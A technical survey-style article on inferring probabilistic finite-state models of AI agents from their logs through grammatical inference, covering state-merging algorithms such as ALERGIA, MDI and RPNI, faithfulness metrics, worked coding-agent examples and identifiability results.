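# Learning probabilistic models of AI agents from their logs by grammatical inference

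## Agent logs, probabilistic automata and what a faithful model means

Grammatical inference is the branch of machine learning that recovers a grammar or a finite-state machine from example sequences produced by some source. Software engineers have long applied it to the logs of web services, network protocols and malware. In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied it to AI agents, which are programs in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and reads the result. State merging, one family of grammatical-inference methods, takes the logs of many agent runs and builds a small finite-state machine with probabilities on its transitions. An engineer can read the machine, use it to predict the agent's behavior, or compute from it how likely the agent is to do something it should not. The machine is useful for these purposes only if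 it resembles the agent, and resemblance can mean several different things.

### What an agent's log contains

Most agent logs come from instrumentation, the wrappers and hooks in the agent's code that write a record whenever the agent calls the language model or a tool. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that these records commonly include the inputs and results of each call, its timing and cost, and the links between calls in the same run. They less often include the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. Each record has fixed fields, but the content (a user's question, a tool's output) is mostly free text.

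There is a lot of that text. A single task from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports for coding agents, may involve dozens of file reads, shell commands and reasoning steps, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), and the record of a long task can exceed one hundred thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The model also samples its output, so two runs on the same task will rarely match line for line. *AgentTrails* (2026) gives this randomness as a reason why comparing raw traces directly, as sequences, is so difficult. (A trace is the recorded sequence of steps of one run.)

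The solution is an abstraction, a rule that maps each log entry to one activity from a finite set. For the coding agent SWE-agent, *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) sorted 175 raw commands into seven categories (search, navigate, edit, execute, submit, user and assistant), then added the type of each message to get 24 activities. The rule is mechanical and uses the function name if a message contains a tool call. Otherwise it uses an action tag or a command word, and if there is neither, the sender's role and the kind of content.

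Conversation needs looser labelling. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a language model reads all the sessions, writes a shared vocabulary and uses it to label every turn, so that replies which differ only in wording become one activity. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model for labelling, but each label covers both what the agent did and what came back. The agent in that study does penetration testing, which means it looks for ways to break into a test computer. When it listed its administrator rights, the resulting activity covered both the query and the discovery that those rights were exploitable.

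Wang and colleagues warn that records with the same structure may differ in meaning. If the abstraction discards a distinction before learning starts, no later step can restore it.

### A coding agent with three activities

Suppose a coding agent's log reduces to edit, test and submit. In each of 200 runs, the agent edits and tests, then either submits its work, which ends the run, or goes back to editing. It submits after the first test in 60 of the 200 runs, after the second in 84 of the remaining 140, and after the third in 34 of the remaining 56. From then on it submits at a rate of 0.6 per test. The submission rate is therefore 0.3 at the first test and about 0.6 at every later one, and we assume that 0.3 and 0.6 are the agent's true rates.

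The abstraction matters even in this small example. Suppose the agent submits exactly when the tests pass. If the model has a single activity for testing, the agent's choice looks random, and the 0.3 measures how often a first patch passes, which depends on the tests as well as the agent. If the model has separate activities for "test passed" and "test failed", the agent's choice after each is certain, and only the test result is random.

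*Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) assigns a probability distribution over traces to the closed loop of agent and environment. The models in *ATLAS* also cover the agent's behaviour and the target computer's responses together. A model learned on one set of tasks may therefore be wrong about another, even if the agent hasn't changed.

### Four kinds of probabilistic model

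A *Markov chain* is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The simplest one for the coding agent has a start state and one state per activity. Edit leads to test with probability 1. Test leads to either submit or edit, and the same two probabilities apply to every test in the run. At the agent's true rates, 200 runs contain about 433 tests and 200 submissions, so the chain's probability of submitting after a test is 200/433, or 0.46, which is too high for the first test and too low for all the others.

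A *probabilistic deterministic automaton* can avoid the problem, because two of its states may follow the same activity. In the definition of Verwer and Hammerschmidt (2022), in *FlexFringe*, it has a finite set of activities, a finite set of states with a single start state, a probability F(q) that a trace ends in state q, and a probability T(q, a, q′) that the machine in state q produces activity a and moves to q′. For every state q these add up to one:

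F(q) + Σ T(q, a, q′) = 1, with the sum over all a and q′.

The machine is deterministic if, for each q and a, at most one q′ has a probability above zero. The activities so far then determine which state the machine is in.

Six states are enough to model the coding agent: start, first edit, first test, later edit, later test, and submitted. The first-test state leads to submit with probability 0.3 and to another edit with probability 0.7. For the later-test state, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and every other step is certain. Each trace follows only one path through the machine, so its probability is the product of the step probabilities along that path. For edit, test, edit, test, submit, this is 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.42, which matches the 84 runs out of 200 that produced this trace.

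Verwer and Hammerschmidt advise keeping the ending probability F when the system itself determines where a trace ends, as the coding agent does by submitting. If a step limit cuts the runs off, the endings reflect that limit, and it is usually better to leave F out.

In a *hidden Markov model* the activities do not determine the state. Each state has its own probabilities of producing activities and, independently of these, its own probabilities of moving to the next state. Suppose that after a test the agent's patch is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and the log does not record which. The agent submits a sound patch with probability 0.9 and a faulty one with probability 0.1, and otherwise returns to editing. If it returns to editing, the probability that the patch was faulty rises to 0.9. Since the patch may still have been sound, an observer has to keep track of both possibilities,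 and the probability of a trace is a sum over all the state paths that could have produced it.

Gavaldà, Keller and colleagues point out in *PAC-Learning of HMM* that some hidden Markov models have no exact deterministic equivalent with finitely many states. A finite deterministic automaton can still approximate such a model so that no single trace's probability is off by more than a chosen amount, however small, but Verwer and Hammerschmidt add that the automaton can be much larger than the original model. If an agent has hidden state of this kind, a deterministic automaton may predict its behaviour well but be hard to interpret, because many of its states correspond to nothing in particular.

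A *Markov decision process* is a Markov chain in which the probabilities also depend on an input or action chosen at each step. For example, a user might answer each test report with "finish" or "keep going", and the agent might submit with probability 0.9 after "finish" and 0.2 after "keep going". The model assigns no probability to the user's choice. Without a rule for that choice, one can compute only the highest and lowest probability of an outcome over all possible rules. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, learned such models from alternating inputs and outputs and tested their method on slot machines. For agents, Koohestani and colleagues use a Markov chain if everything in the environment has a probability, and a Markov decision process if some tool behaviour is left unspecified.

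They also prove that a finite model exists if the agent's controller keeps only a bounded memory between steps and the abstraction preserves every distinction that affects control. The result does not cover an agent that can write without limit to an external store. Their abstraction also acts on the agent's internal configurations, which someone with only the logs cannot see. The theorem therefore guarantees that a correct model exists, but not that anyone can find it from logs.

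### Learning from logs and learning by asking

Grammatical inference treats traces as words of an unknown language and looks for the automaton that generated them. A passive learner has only a fixed set of traces, while an active learner can query the system. The classical queries, in the wording of *Agentic Automata Learning*, are the membership query ("is this word in the language?") and the equivalence query (whether a proposed automaton is correct).

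State merging is passive, meaning that it learns from existing traces without querying the agent. It arranges the traces in a prefix tree, with a count at each node, and merges nodes whose recorded continuations are similar. This suits agents because their logs usually already exist and new runs cost money. The data are positive only, since a log records what happened but not what could never happen. Membership queries would be awkward anyway, because a question about the next step of an agent that samples its actions has no yes-or-no answer. The learner would have to return the agent to the same point many times and count the actions it takes.

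### Four senses of "faithful"

The strictest requirement is the *right states*, which means that the learned machine has the same states as the true source, up to their names, and the same transitions between them. The six-state automaton meets this requirement, but the chain with a single test state does not. Readers need the right states if they want to treat the machine as an account of how the agent proceeds, for instance to conclude that it treats its first test differently from the rest.

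A machine can give the *right probabilities of whole traces* even if its diagram is misleading. For example, replacing the later-test state with five interchangeable copies would make the diagram misleading without changing the probability of any trace.

Often the user needs only the *right probability of a stated property*. The true probability that the agent submits after at most two tests is 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72, and the crude Markov chain gives 0.71, even though it has the wrong rate at every test. The true probability that the agent needs more than three tests is 0.11, but the chain gives 0.16, which is two fifths too high. Whether a wrong machine is good enough thus depends on the question, and an accurate answer to one question doesn't show that the machine will be accurate on another. *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* (2016) also separates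 the learned model from its property probabilities, establishing convergence for both the learning algorithm and the estimates of those probabilities.

The last sense is *good prediction*, either of the next step or of failure. After a later test, the six-state automaton correctly predicts submit. The chain gives submit a probability of 0.46 after every test, so it always predicts another edit. Over all the steps that follow a test, the automaton is right 65% of the time and the chain 54%. Predicting failure also requires a success or failure label for each past run, because the three activities are the same whether or not the submitted patch works.

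A model with exact trace probabilities would also give exact property probabilities and the best possible next-step forecasts. The converse does not hold, so evidence that a model is faithful in one sense should count only for that sense.

### Replay fitness and cross-entropy

Many studies report replay fitness. Cho and colleagues give a trace a score of k/T if the machine can follow k of its T activities, and define the machine's fitness as the average score over traces. This fitness depends only on which transitions exist, so raising the coding agent's first submission probability from 0.3 to 0.99 does not change it.

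The extreme case is a machine with one state and a loop for every activity. It accepts all the agent's traces, and it accepts submit, submit, edit as well. Its fitness is 1.000. Cross-entropy does depend on the probabilities. It is the average number of bits a model needs per activity on traces it was not fitted to,

−(1/T) Σ log₂ P(aₜ | qₜ),

where qₜ is the machine's state just before activity aₜ; lower is better. The table compares three machines for the coding agent on future runs at its true rates. The one-state machine draws each activity at its overall frequency and stops at submit.

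| Machine | Replay fitness | Probability of edit, test, submit | At most two tests | More than three tests | Cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 1.000 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 1.51 |
| One state per activity, plus start | 1.000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Six states | 1.000 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.38 |

Cho and colleagues got the one-state machine in practice when they ran EDSM on ten datasets of agent traces. EDSM is a state-merging algorithm that normally relies on examples of sequences the system cannot produce. Without such examples, it merged everything into a single state on every dataset and scored 1.000 each time. They also tried to tell failing runs from successful ones by fitness alone, and did no better than chance. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, this was because successful and failed runs used the same transitions and differed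 only in how often they used them.

Low fitness means the agent did things for which the machine has no transition. High fitness needs a second test, because a machine that accepts everything would also score high. Cho and colleagues ruled this out by giving their machines random and shuffled traces. The machines rejected all of the random traces and at least 99.9% of the shuffled ones. This test checks only which activity may follow which, so a machine could pass it with any transition probabilities.

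Cross-entropy has its own weakness, as the last two rows of the table show. One machine has the wrong rate at every test, yet it scores 0.40 against the other's 0.38, because most steps in this log are certain and the two machines disagree only after a test. The agent's own randomness makes 0.38 the lowest score any model can achieve on average. For a real agent this minimum is unknown, so cross-entropy can rank two machines without measuring how far the better one is from the agent.

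## How state-merging algorithms build a model from traces

The six-state automaton for the coding agent came from the agent's true rates, which are unknown in practice. A learner has only the 200 traces and must infer the number of states from them. Finding the smallest machine that fits is NP-hard and hard even to approximate, as Verwer and Hammerschmidt note, so state-merging algorithms search greedily instead. They start with a machine that is far too large and merge pairs of states until every remaining merge fails a test.

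In 1994, Carrasco and Oncina published ALERGIA, one of the first state-merging algorithms for probabilistic automata. Most alternatives keep its overall procedure but replace the test used to decide whether to merge two states.

### The prefix tree and the order of comparison

ALERGIA begins with the prefix tree, which has a counted node for every sequence of activities that begins at least one trace. The coding agent's traces have so much in common that the tree is nearly a straight line, with a branch to submit after each test:

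```
start -edit-> 200 -test-> 200 -edit-> 140 -test-> 140 -edit-> 56 -test-> 56 -edit-> 22 ...
                          \-submit-> 60           \-submit-> 84          \-submit-> 34
```

The first and second tests are separate nodes because different histories lead to them. Dividing each count by the count of the node before it would give a probabilistic automaton that matches the 200 runs exactly. But this automaton would give probability zero to any run longer than the longest in the log, so the algorithm must merge some nodes for the model to generalise.

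The algorithm keeps two sets of nodes. Red nodes are states of the final machine, and blue nodes are the undecided direct successors of red nodes. At the start, only the root is red. ALERGIA takes the blue node with the shortest history (breaking ties alphabetically) and compares it with the red nodes in the same order. It merges the blue node into the first red node that passes the test. If none passes, the blue node turns red and its successors turn blue. The algorithm stops when no blue nodes are left. It never reconsiders a red node, so an early mistake stays in the machine.

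### The Hoeffding test

Two nodes should merge if the agent behaves the same way after both. ALERGIA checks this one step at a time. Suppose n₁ traces visit one node and n₂ visit the other, and a given activity comes next in f₁ and f₂ of them. The two frequencies are compatible if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

ALERGIA applies the same test to every activity and to the share of traces that end at each node. If all the frequencies are compatible, it compares the two nodes that each activity leads to, and continues down the tree. If a test fails at any depth, ALERGIA rejects the merge. A test passes if one of the two nodes has no data to compare.

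The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality. In n independent trials, the observed frequency differs from the true probability by more than a margin of √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) with probability at most α. If the two nodes have the same true probability, their observed frequencies can differ by more than the sum of their margins only if at least one frequency is outside its own margin. The probability of that is at most 2α, which is why *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* gives the significance level as 2α.

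A smaller merge parameter α raises the threshold for declaring two nodes different, so more nodes merge and the machine has fewer states. The test is also conservative, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible true probability. For the coding agent's first and second tests, the threshold at α = 0.05 is almost four standard errors, about twice what a conventional test at the 5% level would require.

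### The coding agent at α = 0.05

The first-edit node fails the comparison with the root, because the agent always edits at the root and always tests after an edit, so the node turns red. The first-test node fails the comparison with both red nodes. The agent submits after 30% of first tests but never at the root, and this difference of 0.30 exceeds the threshold of 0.19 for two nodes with 200 visits each.

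ALERGIA next tries to merge the second edit with the first. A test always follows both edits, so ALERGIA recursively compares the two tests. The agent submitted 60 times out of 200 after the first test and 84 out of 140 after the second, a difference of 0.30 in proportion. This exceeds the threshold of 1.358 × (1/√200 + 1/√140), or about 0.21, so the merge fails and the second edit becomes a separate state. The merge fails only because of what happens two steps after the edits, which ALERGIA would have missed without the recursive comparison.

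The submit node after the first test becomes a state because every trace that reaches it ends there. The node for the second test also can't be merged with any earlier state, so it becomes the sixth red node.

The third edit then fails the comparison with the first, because the third test's submission rate (34 out of 56) differs from the first test's by 0.31, above the threshold of 0.28. It passes the comparison with the second edit, because the second and third tests' rates differ by less than 0.01, well below the threshold of 0.30, and the tests further down all have rates near 0.6, with smaller and smaller counts.

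To carry out the merge, ALERGIA redirects the edit transition from the second test back to the second edit. The second edit then has two test transitions, one to the second test and one to the third, but a state in a deterministic machine can have only one. ALERGIA therefore folds the third test into the second and adds their counts. It merges the submit nodes after these two tests for the same reason. It also folds the fourth edit into the second edit, because an edit after the second test now leads there. The folding continues to the end of the tree, so this single merge turns the whole tail into a loop.

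ALERGIA merges the last remaining submit node with the earlier one, then turns counts into probabilities by dividing each transition's count by the number of visits to the state it leaves. The probability of submitting is 60/200 = 0.30 from the first-test state and 0.60 from the later-test state, which has 140 submissions in about 233 visits. The result is the six-state automaton, and the estimate for the loop now uses every test after the first.

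### Fewer traces, or a smaller α

The result depends on the amount of data and α. The table gives the thresholds for the three pairs of test nodes. The twenty runs in its last column are drawn at the same rates.

| Nodes compared | Difference in submission rate | Threshold, 200 runs, α = 0.05 | Threshold, 200 runs, α = 0.005 | Threshold, 20 runs, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second test | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
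| First and third test | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Second and third test | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.94 |

With twenty runs, ALERGIA can no longer distinguish the first test from the second, or even from the start of the run, where the threshold is 0.61. It compares the first test with the start before comparing it with the second test, and the resulting machine has three states, one of which combines the start with every test. The probability of submitting from this state is 0.32, so according to the model nearly a third of runs submit before editing anything, which the agent never did. Verwer and Hammerschmidt had the same problem with a demonstration set of 20 traces. At their tool's default α of 0.01, ALERGIA returned a single state, and they had to raise α to 0.95 to get a sensible machine with three states.

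At α = 0.005 with all 200 runs, the mistake is harder to see. ALERGIA still keeps the first and second tests separate, but the third test is now compatible with both, so its place in the model depends on the order of comparison. ALERGIA compares the third edit with the first edit before the second, and merges it with the first. The loop therefore returns to the first edit, and the submission probability alternates between about 0.38 and 0.60 from one test to the next. This machine has six states, like the correct one, and its replay fitness is 1.000, but it gives a probability of 0.16 for needing more than three tests, when the true value is 0.11.

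One remedy is to try every red node and take the best match, instead of the first acceptable one. Verwer and Hammerschmidt score a merge by adding up how far each difference falls below its threshold, over all the pairs compared. With this score, the third edit correctly merges with the second. They also usually process the most visited blue node first, so that the early merges are based on the most evidence. They still call the choice of order-related settings an open problem.

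### Which counts to test, and what to do with rare nodes

After a merge, the next test can use either the combined counts or the original ones. *Learning probabilistic finite automata* (de la Higuera, 2013) gives an example that uses combined counts, with 1,000 strings of the letters a and b and α set to 0.05. The node reached by a passes the test against the root, so the two merge, and folding brings the root to 1,341 visits, of which 660 are endings. The node reached by b has 225 endings in 340 visits. The ending frequencies are 0.49 for the root and 0.66 for this node, which differ by more than the threshold of 0.11, so the node becomes a separate state. The finished machine has two states, compared with 38 nodes in the original tree.

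Combining counts gives later tests more data, but *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* objects that two samples combined because they passed a similarity test no longer form an independent sample, which the Hoeffding test assumes. The version of ALERGIA in that paper therefore runs every test on an untouched copy of the prefix tree. The choice of counts seems to matter little in practice. The paper reports only minor differences between the two approaches in a few experiments, and in de la Higuera's example the b node would also fail on its original counts.

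Rarely visited nodes are a bigger worry. ALERGIA merges two nodes unless there is evidence that they differ, so it will nearly always merge a node with few visits. Verwer and Hammerschmidt describe such merges as somewhat arbitrary. If a coding agent does something unusual in 3 of 200 runs, the threshold between the node that follows and a node with 200 visits is 0.88 at α = 0.05. Almost any behaviour after the unusual step could then be accepted as similar enough to merge. The usual protection is to set a minimum number of visits (30 in de la Higuera's example) for a node to be considered for merging. But by default, Verwer and Hammerschmidt's software also leaves nodes below the minimum out of the finished machine unless an earlier merge has absorbed them. An engineer looking for rare misbehaviour may therefore miss it with or without a minimum count.

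### Other criteria for merging

ALERGIA tests each pair of nodes separately. According to *Probabilistic DFA Inference Using Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Minimality* (Thollard, Dupont and de la Higuera, 2000), this criterion is purely local and doesn't explicitly limit how much the finished machine's distribution can differ from that of the traces. The paper proposes minimal divergence inference (MDI), which measures this difference directly using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits per trace needed to encode traces from one distribution with a code designed for another. MDI accepts a merge if the added divergence is small relative to the reduction in the machine's size. On a travel-information language task, MDI significantly outperformed ALERGIA.

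For the coding agent, replacing the six-state automaton with the Markov chain that has one test state adds 0.14 bits of divergence per run and removes three transitions, or about 0.05 bits per transition removed. MDI accepts the change if its threshold is above that figure. Because the divergence is an average, 20 runs with the same rates would give the same figure. A fixed MDI threshold therefore makes no allowance for sampling error, whereas ALERGIA's threshold widens when there is less data.

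Verwer and Hammerschmidt raise a different objection to local tests. One merge can fold together hundreds of nodes, each with its own test, and a few of those tests will probably fail by chance even when the merge is correct. The algorithm then rejects the merge, and the machine ends up too large. A likelihood-ratio test avoids this by testing the whole merge at once. It compares how probable the traces are under the machines before and after the merge, and rejects the merge if that probability drops by more than chance would explain, given the number of parameters removed.

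For the same two coding-agent machines, the test statistic (twice the loss in log-likelihood) is about 40 on 200 runs. With three parameters removed, a value that high would occur by chance about once in a hundred million times, so the merge is rejected and the model keeps the distinction between first and later tests. On 20 runs the statistic is about 4, which has a probability of 0.26, and the statistical test would accept the simpler machine. This calculation follows Verwer and Hammerschmidt in counting every transition as a parameter. However, only one of the three is free, because most of the steps are certain and the two probabilities after a test must add up to one. With one parameter, the probability would be just under 0.05 and the merge would be narrowly rejected. On small logs, the way parameters are counted can therefore change how many states the agent appears to have.

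Akaike's information criterion needs no threshold. It accepts a merge if the number of parameters removed exceeds the loss in log-likelihood. For the coding agent, the merge removes 3 parameters. The loss in log-likelihood is 20 on the full log, so the two states stay separate, but only 2 on a tenth of the log, so they are merged.

The k-tails method, which software engineers often use, compares states only by the next k steps. With k = 1, it would merge the coding agent's first and second edits, because a test follows each and they differ only in the step after that, while k = 2 would keep them separate. A small k saves time and avoids comparisons deep in the tree, where the counts are low, but using one means assuming that every important difference between states shows up within k steps.

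### Why evidence-driven merging and RPNI need negative examples

RPNI and evidence-driven state merging (EDSM) learn ordinary automata, which accept or reject a sequence without giving it a probability. RPNI accepts the first merge that creates no contradiction. EDSM first scores the possible merges by how many pairs of nodes each would combine, on the view that a merge that passes more checks has more evidence for it.

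In both cases, a contradiction arises when a merge joins a node where a sequence must be accepted to one where a sequence must be rejected. An agent's log contains no sequences that must be rejected. When RPNI processes the coding agent's tree, it therefore merges the first edit with the root, then the first test, then the submission. The result is one state with a loop for each activity. EDSM's scores can change the order of these merges but cannot prevent any of them, which is why Cho and colleagues got a single state on all ten of their agent datasets.

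RPNI still fails if we treat each activity as the machine's output. A deterministic machine must give the same output whenever the history and the input are the same, but the coding agent sometimes submits and sometimes goes back to editing after the same first test, so no deterministic machine fits these traces. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) gives another example, in which RPNI fails because a simulated car alarm occasionally malfunctions.

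ALERGIA can learn from positive examples because it uses the frequencies. The agent submits after 30% of first tests and 60% of second tests, which is evidence against merging the two states, even though the same activities can follow both. EDSM's score is still useful for choosing which merge to make first, as long as a statistical test determines which merges are allowed.

### Labelled Markov chains and Markov decision processes

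Model-checking software usually expects labels on states instead of transitions. *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* adapts ALERGIA by labelling each node with the activity that led to it and merging only nodes with the same label. The result is a deterministic labelled Markov chain, meaning that no state has two successors with the same label. Converting a machine with labelled transitions into this form can multiply the number of states by up to the number of activities, although the coding agent's model needs six states in either form.

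The labels also prevent some of the worst merges. With twenty runs, the start of the run can no longer merge with a test, so the model no longer includes the impossible early submission. The first and later tests still merge, and the learner returns the Markov chain with one state per activity plus a start, in which the agent submits with probability 0.46 after every test.

Mao and colleagues developed IOALERGIA, a version for Markov decision processes. Its prefix tree has a separate count for each output after each input. If the user answers the coding agent's test reports with "finish" or "keep going", the algorithm compares the agent's responses to "finish" at two nodes, and separately its responses to "keep going". It merges the nodes only if both comparisons pass, along with those further down the tree. At the end, it normalises the counts into probabilities separately for each input.

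Splitting the data this way can leave too little for some comparisons. Suppose users said "keep going" 150 times after the first test but only 10 times after the second. At α = 0.05 the threshold for that input is 0.54, so the comparison would miss even a difference of 0.5 in how often the agent gave a particular response. If users never said it after the second test, the comparison would pass automatically. Mao and colleagues therefore require that whoever chooses the inputs keeps trying all of them. They also record a special error output whenever an input is unavailable, so that the comparison can distinguish two states that accept different inputs. Users of a deployed agent will not try all its inputs equally often, and logs from ordinary use may contain very little data on some of them.

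Neither adaptation tests where traces end. Mao and colleagues assume that the observer stops recording at a time unrelated to the system's behaviour. Another version, for timed systems, also compares the average waiting time at each node and could use the timestamps in agent logs.

### AALpy and FlexFringe

Two open-source tools implement most of these methods. One is AALpy, a Python library built mainly for active learning, to which von Berg and Aichernig added a general framework for state merging. The user chooses the type of machine and supplies up to two functions, one to decide whether two nodes are compatible and one to score a merge. RPNI needs neither function, EDSM's score takes a few lines of code, and IOALERGIA takes about twenty. A setting determines whether the tests use the original tree or the combined counts. The framework handles inputs and outputs directly, so it is the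 more natural choice when an agent's log separates the user's or environment's moves from the agent's own. It is slower than a dedicated program (about seven times slower than the Java library LearnLib when both ran RPNI on a standard benchmark), but it learned machines with over a thousand states in a few minutes on a laptop.

FlexFringe, Verwer and Hammerschmidt's tool, is written in C++ and includes ALERGIA, MDI, the likelihood-ratio test and Akaike's criterion. Each criterion is a single source file, so a user can add another without changing the merging code. Because the program can undo merges quickly, it can search several sequences of merges for the machine with the best Akaike score. It also prints the score of every merge. A score near zero often means that the merge involved rare nodes or came in the wrong order, which is a good reason to check that part of the machine. According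 to von Berg and Aichernig, FlexFringe has more settings than AALpy but needs a workaround for systems with inputs and outputs.

Von Berg and Aichernig used their faulty car alarm to compare several criteria for merging states on the same data. When someone closes the door of a locked car, the alarm fails to register it 10% of the time. With enough traces, IOALERGIA and three variants of it all recovered the right structure. On only 200 traces of 10 to 20 steps each, IOALERGIA at AALpy's default α of 0.05 merged too much and was off by one state. A version that added EDSM's score and used combined counts made only one mistake, as did a version that never merged states in which the lock or the door was in a different position. Both merged the faulty armed state with the working one, which removed information about how to reproduce the fault.

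## What traces can and cannot identify

ALERGIA recovered the coding agent's six states from 200 traces but made mistakes with fewer. The best-known theorem on recovering a machine from its traces, which E. Mark Gold published in 1967, seems to imply that no algorithm could do it, even with unlimited traces.

### Gold's theorem

In Gold's setting, a learner receives sequences from an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each one. The sequences can come in any order and repeat, as long as every sequence in the language appears at least once. The learner identifies the language in the limit if it eventually guesses the right language and never changes that guess, though it may never be able to detect that it has done so. Gold proved that no single learner can do this for all regular languages, which are the sets of sequences that finite automata accept.

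The coding agent can illustrate the proof. Suppose each trace consists of one or more rounds of edit and test, followed by submit. Let Lₙ contain the traces with at most n rounds, and let L∞ contain the traces with any number of rounds. All of these languages are regular. A hostile teacher shows the one-round trace repeatedly until the learner guesses L₁, which it must do eventually because L₁ might be the true language. The teacher then also shows the two-round trace until the learner guesses L₂, and continues in the same way forever. The learner sees every trace in L∞ but never settles on it. Negative examples would defeat this strategy, because the learner could guess L∞ until it saw a trace marked as impossible.

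Agent logs contain no negative examples, so Gold's theorem is a real obstacle for a learner that uses only the set of observed traces. But the theorem doesn't rule out recovering an agent's generator from its logs, because its proof needs a teacher who chooses each trace in response to the learner's last guess, and agent logs aren't produced that way. It also doesn't cover learners that count how often each trace occurs. Johnson (2004) describes a similar argument in linguistics, where people often treat the theorem as the mathematical form of the claim that children, who get little negative evidence, must have innate knowledge of language, although views differ about what the theorem shows.

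### What frequencies add

Suppose each trace is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If a run has at least a 1% chance of including a second round of editing, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs is at most about 1 in 23,000. The absence of a trace from the log is therefore evidence that it is rare or impossible, which is not the case in Gold's setting.

This reasoning needs the lower bound of 1%. In her 1988 report *Identifying Languages from Stochastic Examples*, Dana Angluin showed that if the distribution can be anything at all, random examples make no more classes of languages learnable than Gold's arbitrary examples do. A trace can then be so rare that its absence from the logs is no evidence that the agent can't produce it. But if the learner knows that the distribution belongs to a list whose probabilities a program can compute to any accuracy, it can identify the language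 with probability one, meaning that the samples on which it fails have a total probability of zero. In *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, Kapur and Bilardi (1992) built a learner on the same idea, using a computed lower bound on the probability of each string in each candidate language.

Finite probabilistic automata with fractions as probabilities form a suitable list, but searching it would be infeasible in practice. *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time* (Carrasco and Oncina, 1999) showed that state-merging algorithms can identify the structure of the smallest deterministic automaton that generates the distribution, in time that grows linearly with the size of the sample. The proof used a simplified merging procedure. *Identification in the Limit with Probability One of Stochastic Deterministic Finite Automata* (de la Higuera and Thollard,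 2000) extended the proof to ALERGIA itself and to variants that process the blue nodes in a different order. It also gave an algorithm that identifies the exact probabilities. Exact identification only makes sense for numbers with a finite description, such as fractions, because a learner could approach an arbitrary real number forever without reaching it.

For this to work, the merge parameter α must shrink as the log grows. With a fixed α, each test keeps the same chance of wrongly separating two equivalent nodes, and a larger log requires more tests because its prefix tree is larger. If α shrinks fast enough, for example as 1/n³ for n traces, the expected number of false separations over all log sizes is finite, so with probability one they eventually stop. The threshold for declaring two nodes different still narrows as visits increase, because α affects it only through the logarithm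 of 1/α, so the test eventually detects any real difference between two states. For two nodes with n visits each, the threshold is 0.41 at 200 visits, 0.15 at 2,000 and 0.01 at a million.

Gold's theorem does not prevent an engineer from recovering an agent's generator if the traces are independent and come from one unchanging distribution that a finite deterministic automaton can generate. Even then, recovery is guaranteed only in the limit of infinite data. Clark and Thollard remark that researchers generally consider such results a poor guide to practical usefulness, and de la Higuera and Oncina (2004), in *Learning Stochastic Finite Automata*, proved that a polynomial amount of data is not enough for exact identification. A finite log also cannot prove that an agent is unable to do something. An action that occurs in 1% of runs has a 13% chance of not appearing in 200 runs.

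### One distribution, several machines

Traces carry information about a distribution, and more than one machine can produce the same distribution. Dupont, Denis and Esposito (2005), in *Links between probabilistic automata and hidden Markov models*, give an example with two activities, a and b. One machine has two states and starts in the first with probability 0.4 and in the second with probability 0.6. The other has three states and always starts in the same one. Both give the trace b a probability of 0.07 and agree on every other trace, so no quantity of logs could be used to tell the machines apart.

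Deterministic automata have a standard form. Putting two histories in the same state exactly when they have the same distribution over futures gives the smallest deterministic machine, which is unique up to the names of its states. Carrasco and Oncina's algorithms identify this machine. Machines with hidden state have no such standard form, as Denis, Esposito and Habrard point out in *Learning rational stochastic languages*. If an engineer fits a hidden Markov model to an agent's log and finds a state that looks like "confused", another model without that state may fit equally well.

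Even the smallest deterministic machine describes only the agent's behaviour. Each of its states is a group of histories with the same future, and agents with very different internal workings can produce the same groups.

Denis and Esposito prove in *Rational stochastic languages* that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two given machines, with or without hidden state, have the same distribution. For each sequence it considers, the algorithm lists the probabilities of generating that sequence from every state of both machines. It keeps the sequence only if this list is not a weighted sum of the lists it already has. It can keep at most as many sequences as the two machines have states in total, and if the machines agree on these sequences, they agree on all of them. If they disagree anywhere, they disagree on some trace no longer than their combined number of states. For the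 coding agent's six-state automaton and the four-state Markov chain, that limit is ten activities, but they already differ on the trace edit, test, submit, which has a probability of 0.30 in one and 0.46 in the other. Because the algorithm tests for exact equality, it is of little use for comparing machines learned from two different logs, whose estimated probabilities will nearly always differ slightly.

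### A mixture with no finite deterministic automaton

The third condition can fail for very simple sources. Denis and Esposito show that deterministic automata generate exactly those distributions in which the possible histories lead to only finitely many different distributions over what follows, and they give a small example that has infinitely many. An agent version of this example is a research agent that either searches again or stops at each step. Half of the runs come from a version that searches again with probability 1/2, and the other half from a version that searches again with probability 1/4. The log does not record which version was running.

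| Searches so far | Share of remaining runs from the persistent version | Probability of another search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.472 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.485 |

The less persistent version stops searching sooner on average, so the probability of another search rises towards 0.5 with each search but never reaches it. Because this probability is different after every number of searches, an exact deterministic automaton would need a separate state for each number. On a small log, ALERGIA would probably merge all these states into one with a search probability of about 0.4. As the log grew, it would find more and more states, without limit.

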